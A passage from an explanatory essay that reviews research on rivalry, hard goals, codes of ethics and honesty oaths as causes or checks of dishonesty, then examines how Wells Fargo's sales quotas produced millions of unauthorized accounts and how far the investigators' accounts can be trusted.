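The differences between rivals and non-rivals are large and statistically significant in all three experiments. The money at stake can't explain them, because it was the same in each comparison. The first experiment is small, however. After Kilduff and colleagues excluded participants who doubted that the other student existed, its figures represent 12 of 24 advisers facing a rival and 5 of 41 facing a non-rival. The car dealers in the rivalry group read that they felt "a good deal of rivalry", which may have hinted at how to behave. In both negotiation experiments, rivalry mainly increased vaguer deception, such as describing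 a poor offer as a very strong one, and had no significant effect on false numbers.

Ordinary competition had a less consistent effect. In the imagined negotiation, people were not significantly more likely to deceive a non-rival competitor than an acquaintance, but they said they were more willing to use dirty tactics against the competitor. Their average willingness on a seven-point scale was 2.89 for the competitor and 2.53 for the acquaintance. The earlier studies that Kilduff and colleagues review also conflict. MBA students in a business simulation paid more illegal kickbacks when they competed with each other, but salespeople who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically.

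Concern about status may explain part of the difference. Participants in the last experiment said their self-worth and standing depended more on beating a rival, and those who felt this way cared more about winning than about how they won. *Reputational Stakes and Unethical Behavior* reports two studies of an online trivia competition, with 1,245 people in total. Those who expected public feedback on their performance admitted to more cheating than those who expected private feedback, which agrees with Chao and Larkin's result on social comparison. A company that publishes a sales ranking may therefore add to the pressure even if it pays no bonus for first place.

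In all three of Kilduff and colleagues' experiments, participants who lied were lying to their opponent. Competing companies can more often mislead customers or regulators than each other, and someone who enjoys deceiving a rival may not want to deceive a customer or regulator. The experiments therefore can't establish that rivalry makes a company less honest with the public.

*Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports that rivalry increased risk-taking in both an archival study and a laboratory experiment. This finding may matter more for safety, because a company could respond to a rival by accepting a larger risk without lying to anyone or breaking its own code.

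### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

Some of this research followed a bitter argument in 2009. Ordóñez and colleagues claimed in an article that researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and largely ignored their systematic harm, including dishonesty and a narrow focus on whatever the goal measured. Locke and Latham replied that the article relied on anecdotes and selective citation. They wrote, as quoted by CBS News, that Ordóñez and colleagues should "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". In their rejoinder, Ordóñez and colleagues compared goals to a potent medication that managers should prescribe carefully and monitor closely.

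Much of the heated argument was about scholarship, but the two sides also disagreed about whether dishonesty is a regular side effect of hard goals or an occasional result of badly designed ones. Locke and Latham made a good point that anecdotes can't establish how often goals cause harm. Cases such as Sears and the Ford Pinto lack a comparison group, and writers choose them because something went wrong.

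The later experiments weaken the objection but do not refute it. Cadsby and colleagues compared target bonuses with other pay and found more lying under the bonuses, with no significant gain in output. Anecdotes cannot provide that kind of comparison. But the 2019 research found that people could work towards hard goals without much cheating when the goals stressed learning. That fits Locke and Latham's general defence of goals better than a blanket warning against them, though it also supports their critics' advice to use goals with care.

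The later experiments add little to the thin evidence that a goal alone, without pay attached, leads to misconduct. None of those described above directly replicates the 2004 comparison between an unpaid goal and an instruction to do one's best. Cadsby and colleagues used the same puzzle but paid every group for performance, and Welsh and Ordóñez paid $1 for each goal.

The dozens of papers linking high goals to unethical behaviour that the account in Science Trends mentions don't settle the question either, because journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no link. Two of the less supportive results, Welsh's and Nishioka's, come from student theses. A reliable estimate would have to include such work and separate paid goals from unpaid ones.

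Latham had once settled a similar disagreement more productively, with the psychologist Miriam Erez. In the 1980s they disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best* recounts how they designed experiments together to resolve it, with Locke as mediator. The same approach could work here, with both sides agreeing in advance on what counts as a well-designed goal, assigning it to some people and a plain quota to others, and varying the chance that anyone will check the results.

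## Experiments on whether codes and oaths reduce cheating

Experiments on codes, honesty reminders and oaths have mostly tested people who could gain money by cheating but had no target to reach. Showing people a rule did little to reduce cheating in the better experiments. Asking them to promise to be honest just before they decide has usually reduced it, though not by much.

### Codes and rewards together

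In experiments from 1978 and 1979, the management researchers Harvey Hegarty and Henry Sims had graduate business students make decisions for a simulated company, such as whether to pay kickbacks to purchasing agents. In the first, students behaved less ethically when doing so was profitable, and the threat of punishment somewhat reduced unethical behavior. In the second, a stated ethics policy reduced unethical decisions. A written policy can therefore make some difference even where cheating is profitable, at least in a short exercise with no job at stake. The second experiment also dealt with the company's objectives, but these are different from a target that one salesperson has to reach.

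No published experiment seems to have compared people given an individual performance target, a code, both or neither. This is a serious gap, because a code that works on people without a target may not work on people with one. Suppose 10% of people lie without a target and 30% lie with one. A code that halved lying in both groups would reduce these shares to 5% and 15%, but a code that stopped only people who were barely tempted might reduce them to 5% and 28%. The two codes would look equally effective in an experiment without a target.

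### A code with and without a signature

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American companies to disclose a code of ethics for senior financial officers or explain why they had none. The act did not require anyone to sign the code. *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (Davidson and Stevens, 2013) tested whether signing a code matters.

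In one experiment, 124 students played in pairs as investors and managers. In each of nine rounds, the investor received between $5 and $13 and could send any part of it to the manager. The computer tripled the amount sent, and the manager then decided how much to return. A purely selfish manager would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing. The students changed partners between rounds and never learned who their partners were, so managers had no reputation to protect and nobody could punish them.

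One group played without a code. In a second group, managers saw a short code at the start of every round, with promises such as "I will act responsibly with fairness, honesty, and integrity", and clicked to continue. In the third group, managers saw the same code and chose whether to enter their personal number to certify that they would follow it. The investor learned of their choice before deciding how much to send.

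| | No code | Code only | Code with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the investment returned | 63.5% | 59.5% | 89.3% |
| Same, rounds 1–4 | 64.5% | 74.7% | 100.3% |
| Same, rounds 6–9 | 60.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% |
| Decisions in which the manager returned nothing | 24.4% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Average share of their money that investors sent | 36.9% | 31.7% | 49.6% |

The code alone made no significant difference to what managers returned over the nine rounds (p = 0.54). It may have backfired, since managers in that group started out somewhat more generous than those without a code but ended up less generous, and investors responded by sending less. The group had only 19 managers, however, so the late drop below the no-code level could be chance.

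Certification did much better, but investors still lost money on average, getting back 89.3% of what they had invested. Managers declined to certify only six times, and in five of those cases they returned nothing. With those six cases excluded, managers who had just certified the code still returned nothing about one time in ten.

Davidson and Stevens explain the results with a model by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In this model, most people follow a social norm only if they know that it applies, believe that enough other people follow it, and believe that others expect them to follow it too. A code that managers merely read meets the first condition but does little to convince anyone that other managers will comply. Certification adds a promise, and people generally feel they ought to keep promises. The model fits the decline in the code-only group, where Davidson and Stevens argue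 that the code raised investors' hopes and the managers then disappointed them.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about misconduct. The code never specified how much to return, so a manager who kept most of the money was ungenerous but had not clearly broken a rule or lied. The main tests also treat each decision as independent, although the 19 to 22 managers in each group made up to nine decisions each. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference between certification and the code alone is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is doubtful.

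Executives' signatures on a code may help, as well as the employee's own. Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues (2021), in *Effective, but not all the time*, showed people otherwise identical codes with and without the signatures of the company's executive board, and asked how they would act in various business situations. The signed codes worked better, and it made no difference whether the wording was positive or negative. But the researchers measured only what people said they would do, and people can easily say they would follow a code without doing so.

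### Honesty reminders and the 2021 retraction

For about a decade, many people believed that very small reminders of moral standards could greatly reduce cheating. This belief came largely from a 2008 paper by the behavioural researchers Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, who argued that most people cheat a little, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, drawing attention to moral standards at the right moment should make cheating harder to excuse.

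In one experiment, students first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then solved number puzzles for money, and some of them could exaggerate their scores. Among students who could cheat, those who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average. In another experiment, students signed a statement that the test fell under their university's honour system, and cheating seemed to disappear. That experiment also tested the statement at different rates of pay, but each student earned the same amount for every puzzle and had no target to meet.

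The reminder result did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined repetitions of the Ten Commandments experiment by many laboratories using a procedure agreed in advance. In the main analysis of 19 replications, with 4,674 participants, people who could cheat claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average after the moral reminder than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a tenth of the original effect. The laboratories did not repeat the honour-code experiment, but in 2024 the journal that published the 2008 paper attached an expression of concern about whether its results could be replicated, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

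A second finding had more influence on governments. In 2012, Mazar, Ariely and three colleagues reported that people were more honest on tax and insurance forms if they signed a declaration of truthfulness before filling in the form instead of afterwards. Officials quickly adopted the change, which cost almost nothing. Tests on taxpayers in the United Kingdom and Guatemala had mixed results, BuzzFeed News reported, while the American tax agency credited the method with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in one quarter.

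The five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper later failed to find the effect themselves. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, which they published with Kristal and Whillans in 2020, reported that signing first made no difference in five related experiments or in a large direct replication. In 2021, the three researchers who write the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment at a car insurer, and the journal retracted the paper.

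The failed replications compared signing first with signing last, so everyone in them signed. They are good evidence that moving the signature doesn't help, but they don't show whether signing is better than not signing. Davidson and Stevens's experiment addresses that question more directly because it compared managers who could sign with managers who couldn't.

The problems go beyond these two findings. In September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, after Data Colada found signs of tampering in its data. Retraction Watch reports that Ariely accepted that the data "cannot be trusted" and did not know how this had happened. The journal had also published a replication that did not support the paper's conclusions. Small, surprising experiments on honesty from that period now deserve little weight until someone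 else has repeated them.

### Honesty oaths

Better evidence comes from a trial of honesty oaths, in which people promise to be honest just before they have a chance to cheat. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US to play an online game in which they could evade tax for real money. A panel of 44 researchers proposed, evaluated and selected 21 oaths. Each oath was tested on a separate group of players, and one more group played without an oath. The groups averaged nearly 1,000 people, about 20 times as many as in each group of the 2004 word-puzzle experiment.

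Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. If none of the oaths worked, testing each at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance, so ten is strong evidence that some oaths reduce cheating. The figure for the best oath is probably a little too high, because the largest of 21 estimates is likely to be partly due to luck.

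The wording matters, since everyone played the same game and about half the oaths had no significant effect. Neither experts nor ordinary people correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. Zickfeld and colleagues also found little evidence that the oaths worked better for some kinds of people than for others. A company that writes its own declaration of honesty is therefore largely guessing unless it tests several versions. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary* of the trial gives managers similar advice.

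In most smaller studies, oaths reduced cheating a little. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined seven studies and found that an oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If 30% of people would otherwise cheat, about 25% would cheat after taking an oath. Some participants in the same studies committed themselves to a partner, which had no significant effect on its own. When people committed to both the partner and the oath, the fall in dishonesty was small and no longer significant. That may be worrying for workplaces, where staff often feel loyal to a team that shares their target, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that the oath had stopped working.

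An oath may also affect some kinds of misconduct more than others. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers had to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. The researchers timed them to see who had reported a number without doing the flips. The oath reduced the most blatant lies, such as claiming ten heads in a row, but it did not reduce skipping the flips. Signing for a safety check that nobody ran involves both lying and shirking, and a promise to be truthful might not make anyone do the check.

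Other studies of pledges have had mixed results. Peer, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *How pledges reduce dishonesty*, attribute this partly to differences in experimental design and in what counted as a pledge. That is plausible, given how much results varied between oaths within the large trial. Publication bias may also have contributed, and *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* urges caution about the whole literature. The large trial is less vulnerable to this bias because it reported results for all 21 oaths, including the 11 without a significant effect.

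These effects look too small to cancel out a strong incentive. In Cadsby and colleagues' experiment, the target bonus raised the share of students who claimed false words by 21 percentage points. That is more than twice the effect of the best oath, although the tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison.

### Having a code and enforcing it

Researchers have also compared real organisations. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of studies on how unethical decisions at work relate to the person ("bad apples"), the issue they faced ("bad cases") and the organisation ("bad barrels"). According to Kotzian and colleagues' summary, having a code was associated with *less* ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcing a code and having a good ethical climate were each associated with more ethical behaviour.

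These are correlations, and companies don't adopt codes at random, so they don't establish that codes are useless or harmful, or that enforcement works. Many companies write a code because they work in a risky industry or have just had a scandal. Suppose there are 100 companies in a risky industry, where 10% of staff cheat without a code, and 100 in a safer one, where 4% do. Suppose also that a code reduces cheating by a fifth everywhere, and that 80 of the risky companies and 20 of the safer ones have one.

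| | Companies with a code | Companies without a code |
|---|---|---|
| Risky industry | 80 companies, 8% cheat | 20 companies, 10% cheat |
| Safer industry | 20 companies, 3.2% cheat | 80 companies, 4% cheat |
| Average company | 7.0% cheat | 5.2% cheat |

In this invented example, the code reduces cheating in both industries, yet companies with a code have more cheating on average than companies without one. Researchers can adjust for industry, but not for everything that leads a company to write a code.

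The finding on enforcement, by contrast, may overstate how well enforcement works. Managers who care about honesty probably punish breaches and also set more reasonable targets, hire more carefully and behave better themselves. A code is also easier to enforce where few people break it. When researchers ask the same employees about enforcement and misconduct, those who like their employer may give favourable answers about both. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the conclusion about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, and argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If so, enforcement may have the least effect on the people most likely to cheat.

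Even so, the case for enforcing a code is stronger than the case for merely having one. Enforcement should work because it gives people more to lose by lying, and this fits Hegarty and Sims's result on the threat of punishment. The evidence on having a code is mixed. Kotzian and colleagues report that most of the studies in one more recent review found a positive relationship with ethical behaviour. Two earlier reviews, cited by Davidson and Stevens, concluded that codes were mainly window-dressing to protect companies from legal liability.

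### From a laboratory oath to an annual signature

In an experiment, people take an oath moments before a single decision. An employee with a daily quota who signs a code once a year works about 250 days between signatures. There is some evidence that promises wear off much faster than that. In Davidson and Stevens's experiment, managers certified the code again before every decision, in sessions that lasted just over an hour, and the average amount they returned still fell by about a fifth between the early and late rounds. Some of that fall may have come from managers learning about the game rather than from a weakening promise, and the fall was less clear when the researchers compared slightly different rounds.

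The managers could also decline to certify, which gave the promise some meaning. Staff who refuse to sign their employer's code may lose their jobs, so nearly everyone signs, including people who haven't read it. Colleagues can therefore infer very little from a signature about who intends to comply. If Bicchieri's model is right, staff are influenced more by what they see their colleagues do. A new salesperson who watches three colleagues fake sales and keep their jobs learns that people don't follow the rule, even though they all signed the code.

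Participants in these experiments also had no boss who wanted the money. In a survey that Davidson and Stevens cite, employees gave pressure from peers and supervisors as reasons for breaking a code, and some said they had acted in the company's interest. A salesperson whose manager asks for the day's numbers every afternoon hears about the quota far more often than about the code, and may reasonably conclude that the company cares more about the quota.

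A real code has an advantage over a laboratory oath because an employer can dismiss people who break it. Davidson and Stevens removed both punishment and identification from their experiment, which they argue made it a demanding test of whether a code can work. A company that checks its sales records and acts on what it finds might get much more out of its code than they did. But the managers best placed to notice false sales are often the ones who need those sales to reach their own targets, and ethics training like Wells Fargo's does not change that.

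## Wells Fargo's sales quotas and the accounts they produced

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, handled everyday products such as checking accounts and debit cards and brought in more than half of the bank's revenue from 2007 to 2016. Its strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Customers with several products were significantly more profitable, according to Tayan's *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal*, and the bank could make better lending decisions about people it knew more about. The bank regularly published its average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013, and presented the number's growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked.

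Much of what outsiders know about Wells Fargo's sales quotas comes from two documents, both of which blame the sales goals for the misconduct. The bank's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in 2017, after an inquiry by the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2020 spared the bank prosecution if it kept to the terms for three years, and the bank accepted the attached statement of facts as true.

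### From headquarters to the banker

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, and Matthew Raphaelson, its head of strategic planning and finance, were responsible for the yearly sales goals. They passed the goals down to the regions, which passed them on to the branches. The division's leaders called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

By about 2010, according to the Department of Justice, people in various parts of the division thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted, partly because existing customers already had so many products. Senior leaders still raised the plans nearly every year through 2013. From 2012, the bank regularly lowered its goals partway through the year, and staff largely missed the lower goals too.

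Staff could check their sales performance every day. "Motivator" reports ranked managers by sales, and scorecards showed each employee's progress against the plan. Tayan writes that when a branch missed its daily target, the shortfall was added to the next day's. A branch with a quota of 50 sales that made only 40 would need 60 the following day.

Some regional managers added to the pressure. The independent directors describe how Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly by holding several calls a day about sales results. Tolstedt presented her as a model, and other regions sent their leaders to study her methods. In 2007, when Shelley Freeman's team in Los Angeles had reached 99% of one goal and 93% of another, she wrote to them, "I hate numbers that start with 9!" Her district managers dressed in costumes and formed two lines, and each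 manager ran between the lines to a whiteboard to report the number of sales. In 2012 she apologised for emphasising rankings, which in her experience had encouraged more bad behaviour than good.

The pressure was greatest at the start of the year. In 2003 the bank created "Jump into January", a campaign that set higher daily targets for the month. Managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as sales prospects, and bankers often held back accounts that customers requested in December so that the accounts would count in January. Some areas allowed no paid leave or training that month. Conboy's region continued the campaign through the rest of the year with "Fly into February" and "March into March". In 2013 the bank replaced "Jump into January" with a campaign that ran until March and put more emphasis on the customer's experience, but some employees thought little had changed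 except the name.

Bankers also earned bonuses for sales, and these were a form of threshold pay. To qualify for any bonus, a banker first had to meet minimum requirements, such as a number of products sold per day. Above those minimums, the payouts rose in steps. These were the steps for daily sales in the first quarter of 2012:

| Qualifying sales a day | Payout for the quarter | Extra sales over 63 working days | Extra pay per extra sale |
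|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 | $250 | – | – |
| About 11 | $500 | 126 | $2.00 |
| 13 | $800 | 126 | $2.40 |

The last two columns are approximate and assume a quarter has 63 working days. A banker who moved up a step by faking two sales every day would have earned only about $2 per fake sale. But a banker who was five sales short of a step at the end of the quarter could have gained $250 or $300 by faking five. The bonus therefore gave bankers a strong reason to cheat near a threshold, as in the invented company with the $800 bonus, but a fairly weak reason to cheat every day.

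### How unwanted accounts raised the next goal

Sales goals that rise every year get harder to meet honestly if the previous year's sales included accounts that nobody wanted. Suppose a branch opens 100 accounts in a year, and customers want 80 of them. If headquarters then sets a growth goal of 10% and real demand stays the same, the branch has to open 110 accounts, but customers still want only 80.

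| Year | Accounts opened | Wanted | Unwanted | Unwanted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 110 | 80 | 30 | 27% |
| 3 | 121 | 80 | 41 | 34% |
| 4 | 133 | 80 | 53 | 40% |

The total grows by 10% a year, but the unwanted accounts more than double in two years because they account for all of the growth. Each year's unwanted accounts also become part of the base for the next goal. If headquarters counted only the 80 wanted accounts when it set the goal, the branch would need 88 in the second year. It would still fall 8 short, but its goal for the third year would stay at 88 rather than rise to 121.

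Regional leaders made this argument to headquarters at the time, saying that the baseline included many "junk" accounts. The independent directors found that senior leaders generally took such complaints as an attempt to negotiate easier goals. The Department of Justice likewise concluded that those who set the goals rarely allowed for accounts that came from misconduct.

Leaders at headquarters tolerated bad accounts because they feared that if they were too strict about quality, bankers would also open fewer of the accounts that customers did use. Many witnesses told Shearman & Sterling that Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. This reasoning makes much less sense if some of the other nine are forged rather than merely useless, and the bank's sales figures did not distinguish forged accounts from useless ones.

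### What the staff did

The simplest method was to open an account for an existing customer without asking. Allegations of this kind, which the bank filed under "customer consent", made up 39% of all sales misconduct allegations between early 2008 and early 2016. Staff forged signatures and applied for credit cards in customers' names. They also ordered debit cards and invented PINs for them, often because the bank gave staff credit for online banking profiles, which required an active debit card. Some moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look used.

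Staff also altered customers' contact details, sometimes to stop them from finding out about unauthorized accounts. According to the Department of Justice, millions of customer accounts carried a Wells Fargo email address, a generic false phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. The bank surveyed customers about service to balance its emphasis on sales, but some employees entered false phone numbers to keep unhappy customers out of the results. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 phone numbers for this reason.

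Customers agreed to other accounts but had little use for them. Bankers persuaded people to open second and third checking accounts, and one manager in Arizona complained that district managers were teaching branches to do this by inventing needs. Many employees had relatives open accounts. The independent directors mention a branch manager whose two daughters, husband, brother and father had 81 accounts between them. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a partisan staff report based partly on press coverage, says bankers told customers who didn't want a credit card that one would come anyway and they should tear it up.

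Not all of this was misconduct. A man who agrees to open a fourteenth account to help his sister keep her job at the bank is not being deceived, and neither is anyone else, although the bank gets no real business from it. But a banker who says that an optional debit card "comes with" an account has misled the customer, even if the customer then signs for it. The best-known estimates can miss such sales because they cover only accounts that customers may not have authorised.

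### How many accounts

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016), the settlement that made the scandal national news, gives the most precise figures. It records the bank's own finding that employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted applications for 565,443 credit cards that "may not have been authorized". Many later descriptions combine these figures as "two million fake accounts".

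That description is too definite. The accountancy firm PwC had searched the bank's data for deposit accounts with suspicious records, such as those where money had arrived from another of the customer's accounts and little else had happened. A customer who willingly opened a savings account, moved in the minimum deposit and then forgot about it could leave the same record. The directors' data analysts used PwC's set of accounts without testing it independently, and described the accounts as potentially, but not necessarily, the result of faked deposits.

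The Bureau was more cautious in its own findings, which put the total at "hundreds of thousands" of unauthorised deposit accounts and "tens of thousands" of credit cards. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied these findings, so Tayan is wrong to write that the bank admitted to as many as two million. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee also dropped the qualification for the deposit accounts, listing 1.5 million of them as opened and temporarily funded by staff.

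In August 2017, Wells Fargo raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts, after extending the review to cover January 2009 to September 2016. This total can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate, which covered only May 2011 to July 2015. It is also an estimate of suspicious accounts, so it may include many that customers had agreed to.

Both estimates may be too high, but they may also be too low. The practices went back to at least 2002, long before the period either review covered, and the estimates leave out other products, such as more than 5,500 questionable renters and life insurance policies that the bank later identified. In 2020 Wells Fargo admitted that it had opened "millions of accounts or financial products that were unauthorized or fraudulent" between 2002 and 2016. The admission is much stronger evidence of a total in the millions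 than the 2016 estimate is, but it covers 14 years and more kinds of product, and it gives no exact number.

Most of the suspicious accounts cost customers nothing directly. About 85,000 of the 1.5 million deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling about $2 million, or roughly $24 each. The fees are a poor measure of the harm because the bank also admitted to misusing customers' personal information and damaging some people's credit ratings.

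### Whether harder goals caused the misconduct

The directors hired FTI Consulting, a data analysis firm, to study trends in misconduct and account quality. FTI counted the allegations in the bank's investigations database and the resulting dismissals and resignations.

| | April–June 2007 | October–December 2013 | January–March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 | 1,469 | 958 |
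| Resulting dismissals and resignations | 61 | 447 | 162 |

Part of the rise reflects growth in the workforce, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and the peak, and departures per employee quadrupled. Earlier, internal investigators counted 63 cases of sales manipulation in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004.

FTI also examined the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial sum. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. The independent directors concluded that the link between sales goals and bad behaviour was "clearly seen in the data", because misconduct rose and quality fell as the goals became harder.

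The data on allegations can't support that much confidence. An allegation enters the database only if somebody notices a problem and reports it, and the bank's efforts to detect problems changed a great deal. Around 2011 it set up a team to monitor sales quality, and in 2012 it introduced a report card on each branch's sales. Allegations peaked in the last quarter of 2013, when the bank was investigating its Los Angeles branches and the *Los Angeles Times* was publishing articles about them. By then the bank had slightly lowered its goals for the year. It then paused its proactive monitoring into early 2014 while it looked for the cause of the problem, which would have reduced the number of cases it found just as the goals were coming down again.

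The rise probably didn't come mainly from people reporting weak or trivial complaints, because a smaller share of allegations should then have ended in a departure. Among allegations likely to have affected customers, departures equalled about 32% of the total both in early 2008 and at the end of 2013. But these figures can't rule out the possibility that better monitoring found more cases that were just as serious.

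The funding rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone making a complaint, and most of its fall came before the new monitoring. But it has other problems. Customers may have had less money to deposit during the recession that began in 2007, and the bank took over thousands of branches when it bought its rival Wachovia. The recovery is also hard to interpret because by the end of 2013 the bank had made the funding rate part of bankers' bonus plans, which gave them a reason to open fewer useless accounts but also to fake deposits into them.

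A high funding rate also doesn't mean that staff were honest. After 2009, Los Angeles had a consistently better funding rate than the Community Bank as a whole, yet the Los Angeles and Orange County region had more suspected faked deposits per employee than any other. FTI still found the better rate after removing the suspect accounts. The funding rate seems useful for detecting accounts that customers ignored, but not for detecting fraud.

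The January campaign is a more convincing test. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below the monthly average. The bank had raised the daily targets for that month, while its staff, products and controls were presumably much the same as in December. The accounts that bankers had held back from December should have raised January's rate, since customers had asked for them. Customers may have less to deposit after Christmas, and comparing January funding rates at other banks could test this. Even so, the January dip is hard to explain by changes in detection.

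In 2004, Wells Fargo's internal investigators reported that two similar banks had significantly reduced dismissals of this kind after revising their sales incentives. Two banks are a very small sample, and they may have tightened their controls too.

High staff turnover may have contributed. At least 30% of the Community Bank's staff left in every 12-month period from 2011 to 2015, and the figure reached 41% in 2012, so many branches relied on inexperienced people. But turnover is only partly a separate explanation, because some of those people left because of the sales pressure. The goals very likely caused a large part of the misconduct, though the evidence doesn't show how large. The fivefold rise in allegations doesn't necessarily mean that cheating rose fivefold.

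### Pressure or pay

A salesperson with a quota may cheat to earn a bonus or to avoid trouble. To find out which mattered more at Wells Fargo, Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in an employee's dismissal or resignation. Most of these employees had admitted what they did. They often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. One branch employee recalled that everyone knew what it meant when the manager said late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts.

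The records were not a random sample, and the lawyers deliberately included a disproportionate number of managers. The independent directors also did not count how many people cited each motive. They acknowledged that the explanations may have been somewhat self-serving, since someone caught forging a signature probably finds it easier to blame the boss than to admit wanting the money.

A 2004 document, written well before the scandal, supports the finding. In it, the bank's internal investigators concluded that staff felt unable to meet their goals without cheating, and that "fear of losing their jobs" was the incentive. The fear had some basis, since witnesses said that managers sometimes dismissed or reassigned people for missing sales goals, although the inquiry could not establish how often. The size of the bonuses also supports the finding, because about $2 for each extra sale is a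 poor reward for risking a job.

Bonuses still mattered. According to Tayan, they could add 15 to 20% to a personal banker's salary, but only up to 3% to a teller's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees acted both to meet sales goals and to earn rewards. In a 2004 email to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, Tolstedt wrote that a bank that paid its bankers for sales per day alone would be "asking for trouble".

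Pay and pressure are also hard to separate as motives because, after 2010, the bank based both bonuses and performance ratings on sales goals. A banker who missed the goal could lose the bonus and get a bad review. Sales also counted for a third of the bonus requirements for district managers, who supervised the branch managers. A banker who opened a false account because a manager kept calling may therefore have been under pressure from someone seeking a bonus, and abolishing the bankers' own bonuses would not have removed that pressure.

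Wells Fargo's bankers could lose their jobs if they missed their sales goals, while the students given a mere goal in the 2004 word-puzzle experiment lost nothing if they missed theirs. The Wells Fargo case therefore doesn't prove that a mere goal leads people to lie. Keeping a job can work like a very large threshold payment, even though it isn't written into any bonus plan.

### How far to trust the directors' account

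The directors' independence matters because so much of this evidence comes from them. They appointed four fellow directors to oversee the inquiry and described Shearman & Sterling as independent counsel. The firm interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors did not disclose in the report that the same firm was defending them in a shareholder lawsuit over the scandal, according to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*.

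Lawyers for David Julian, the bank's former chief auditor, made this objection in court in 2021, when a regulator was relying on the report to seek a $7 million penalty from him. They argued that the directors had a clear motive to excuse themselves and that the directors' lawyers could not be impartial about their own clients. They also pointed out that the conclusions rested almost entirely on unsworn statements, mostly from people the report did not name. Julian had an obvious interest in discrediting the report, but Howell Jackson, a Harvard law professor who had written a case study of it, also told American Banker that its conclusions very likely reflected the interests of the law firm's clients.

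An anonymous person familiar with the firm's work denied any conflict and said that close attention from regulators and law enforcement had kept the inquiry impartial. That argument is reasonable for facts those agencies could check, but less persuasive for judgements about the board. Within a year of the report, a federal judge had allowed the shareholders' case against the directors to proceed, and the Federal Reserve had criticised the board for not demanding more detailed plans from management. The directors had conceded that last point in their own report, but presented it as something they could have done better rather than as a serious failure.

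Like the directors, the Department of Justice found that the sales goals exceeded real demand, that managers responded with extreme pressure, and that bad accounts inflated the next year's goals. Prosecutors described the conduct more harshly, as fraud, identity theft and the falsification of bank records by thousands of employees. They also wrote that managers throughout the division explicitly directed or implicitly encouraged unlawful and unethical conduct. The directors had found frequent complaints of such behavior by branch managers, but only nine records in which an employee accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct.

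FTI and the prosecutors differ most on how much these accounts affected the number of products per household reported to investors. FTI calculated that removing all the unfunded and suspect accounts would have lowered the number by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from about six. The prosecutors wrote that unused and unauthorised products had a substantial effect on it, and reported that as many as 10% of the products counted had gone unused for a year. That would be about 0.6 products per household.

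Both calculations could be right. The bank usually closed unfunded checking and savings accounts within 90 days, so a fake account counted in full towards a banker's quota but soon dropped out of the household figure. Unused debit cards could stay in the household figure for up to four years. The directors' small number is therefore a poor measure of how many useless products the quotas produced.

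The prosecutors' account is not fully independent of the directors' either. The bank's board gave the prosecutors evidence and several presentations, and in return the agreement credits the board with a "detailed and transparent independent internal investigation". The bank also negotiated the statement of facts and promised not to contradict it in public. Still, a company has little reason to admit to crimes that did not happen, and the prosecutors had access to evidence from several federal agencies. The shared findings about quotas and pressure are therefore fairly reliable. The directors' account of what they knew, and of who was to blame for keeping them uninformed, calls for more caution.

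## Why Wells Fargo's code and controls did not stop the misconduct

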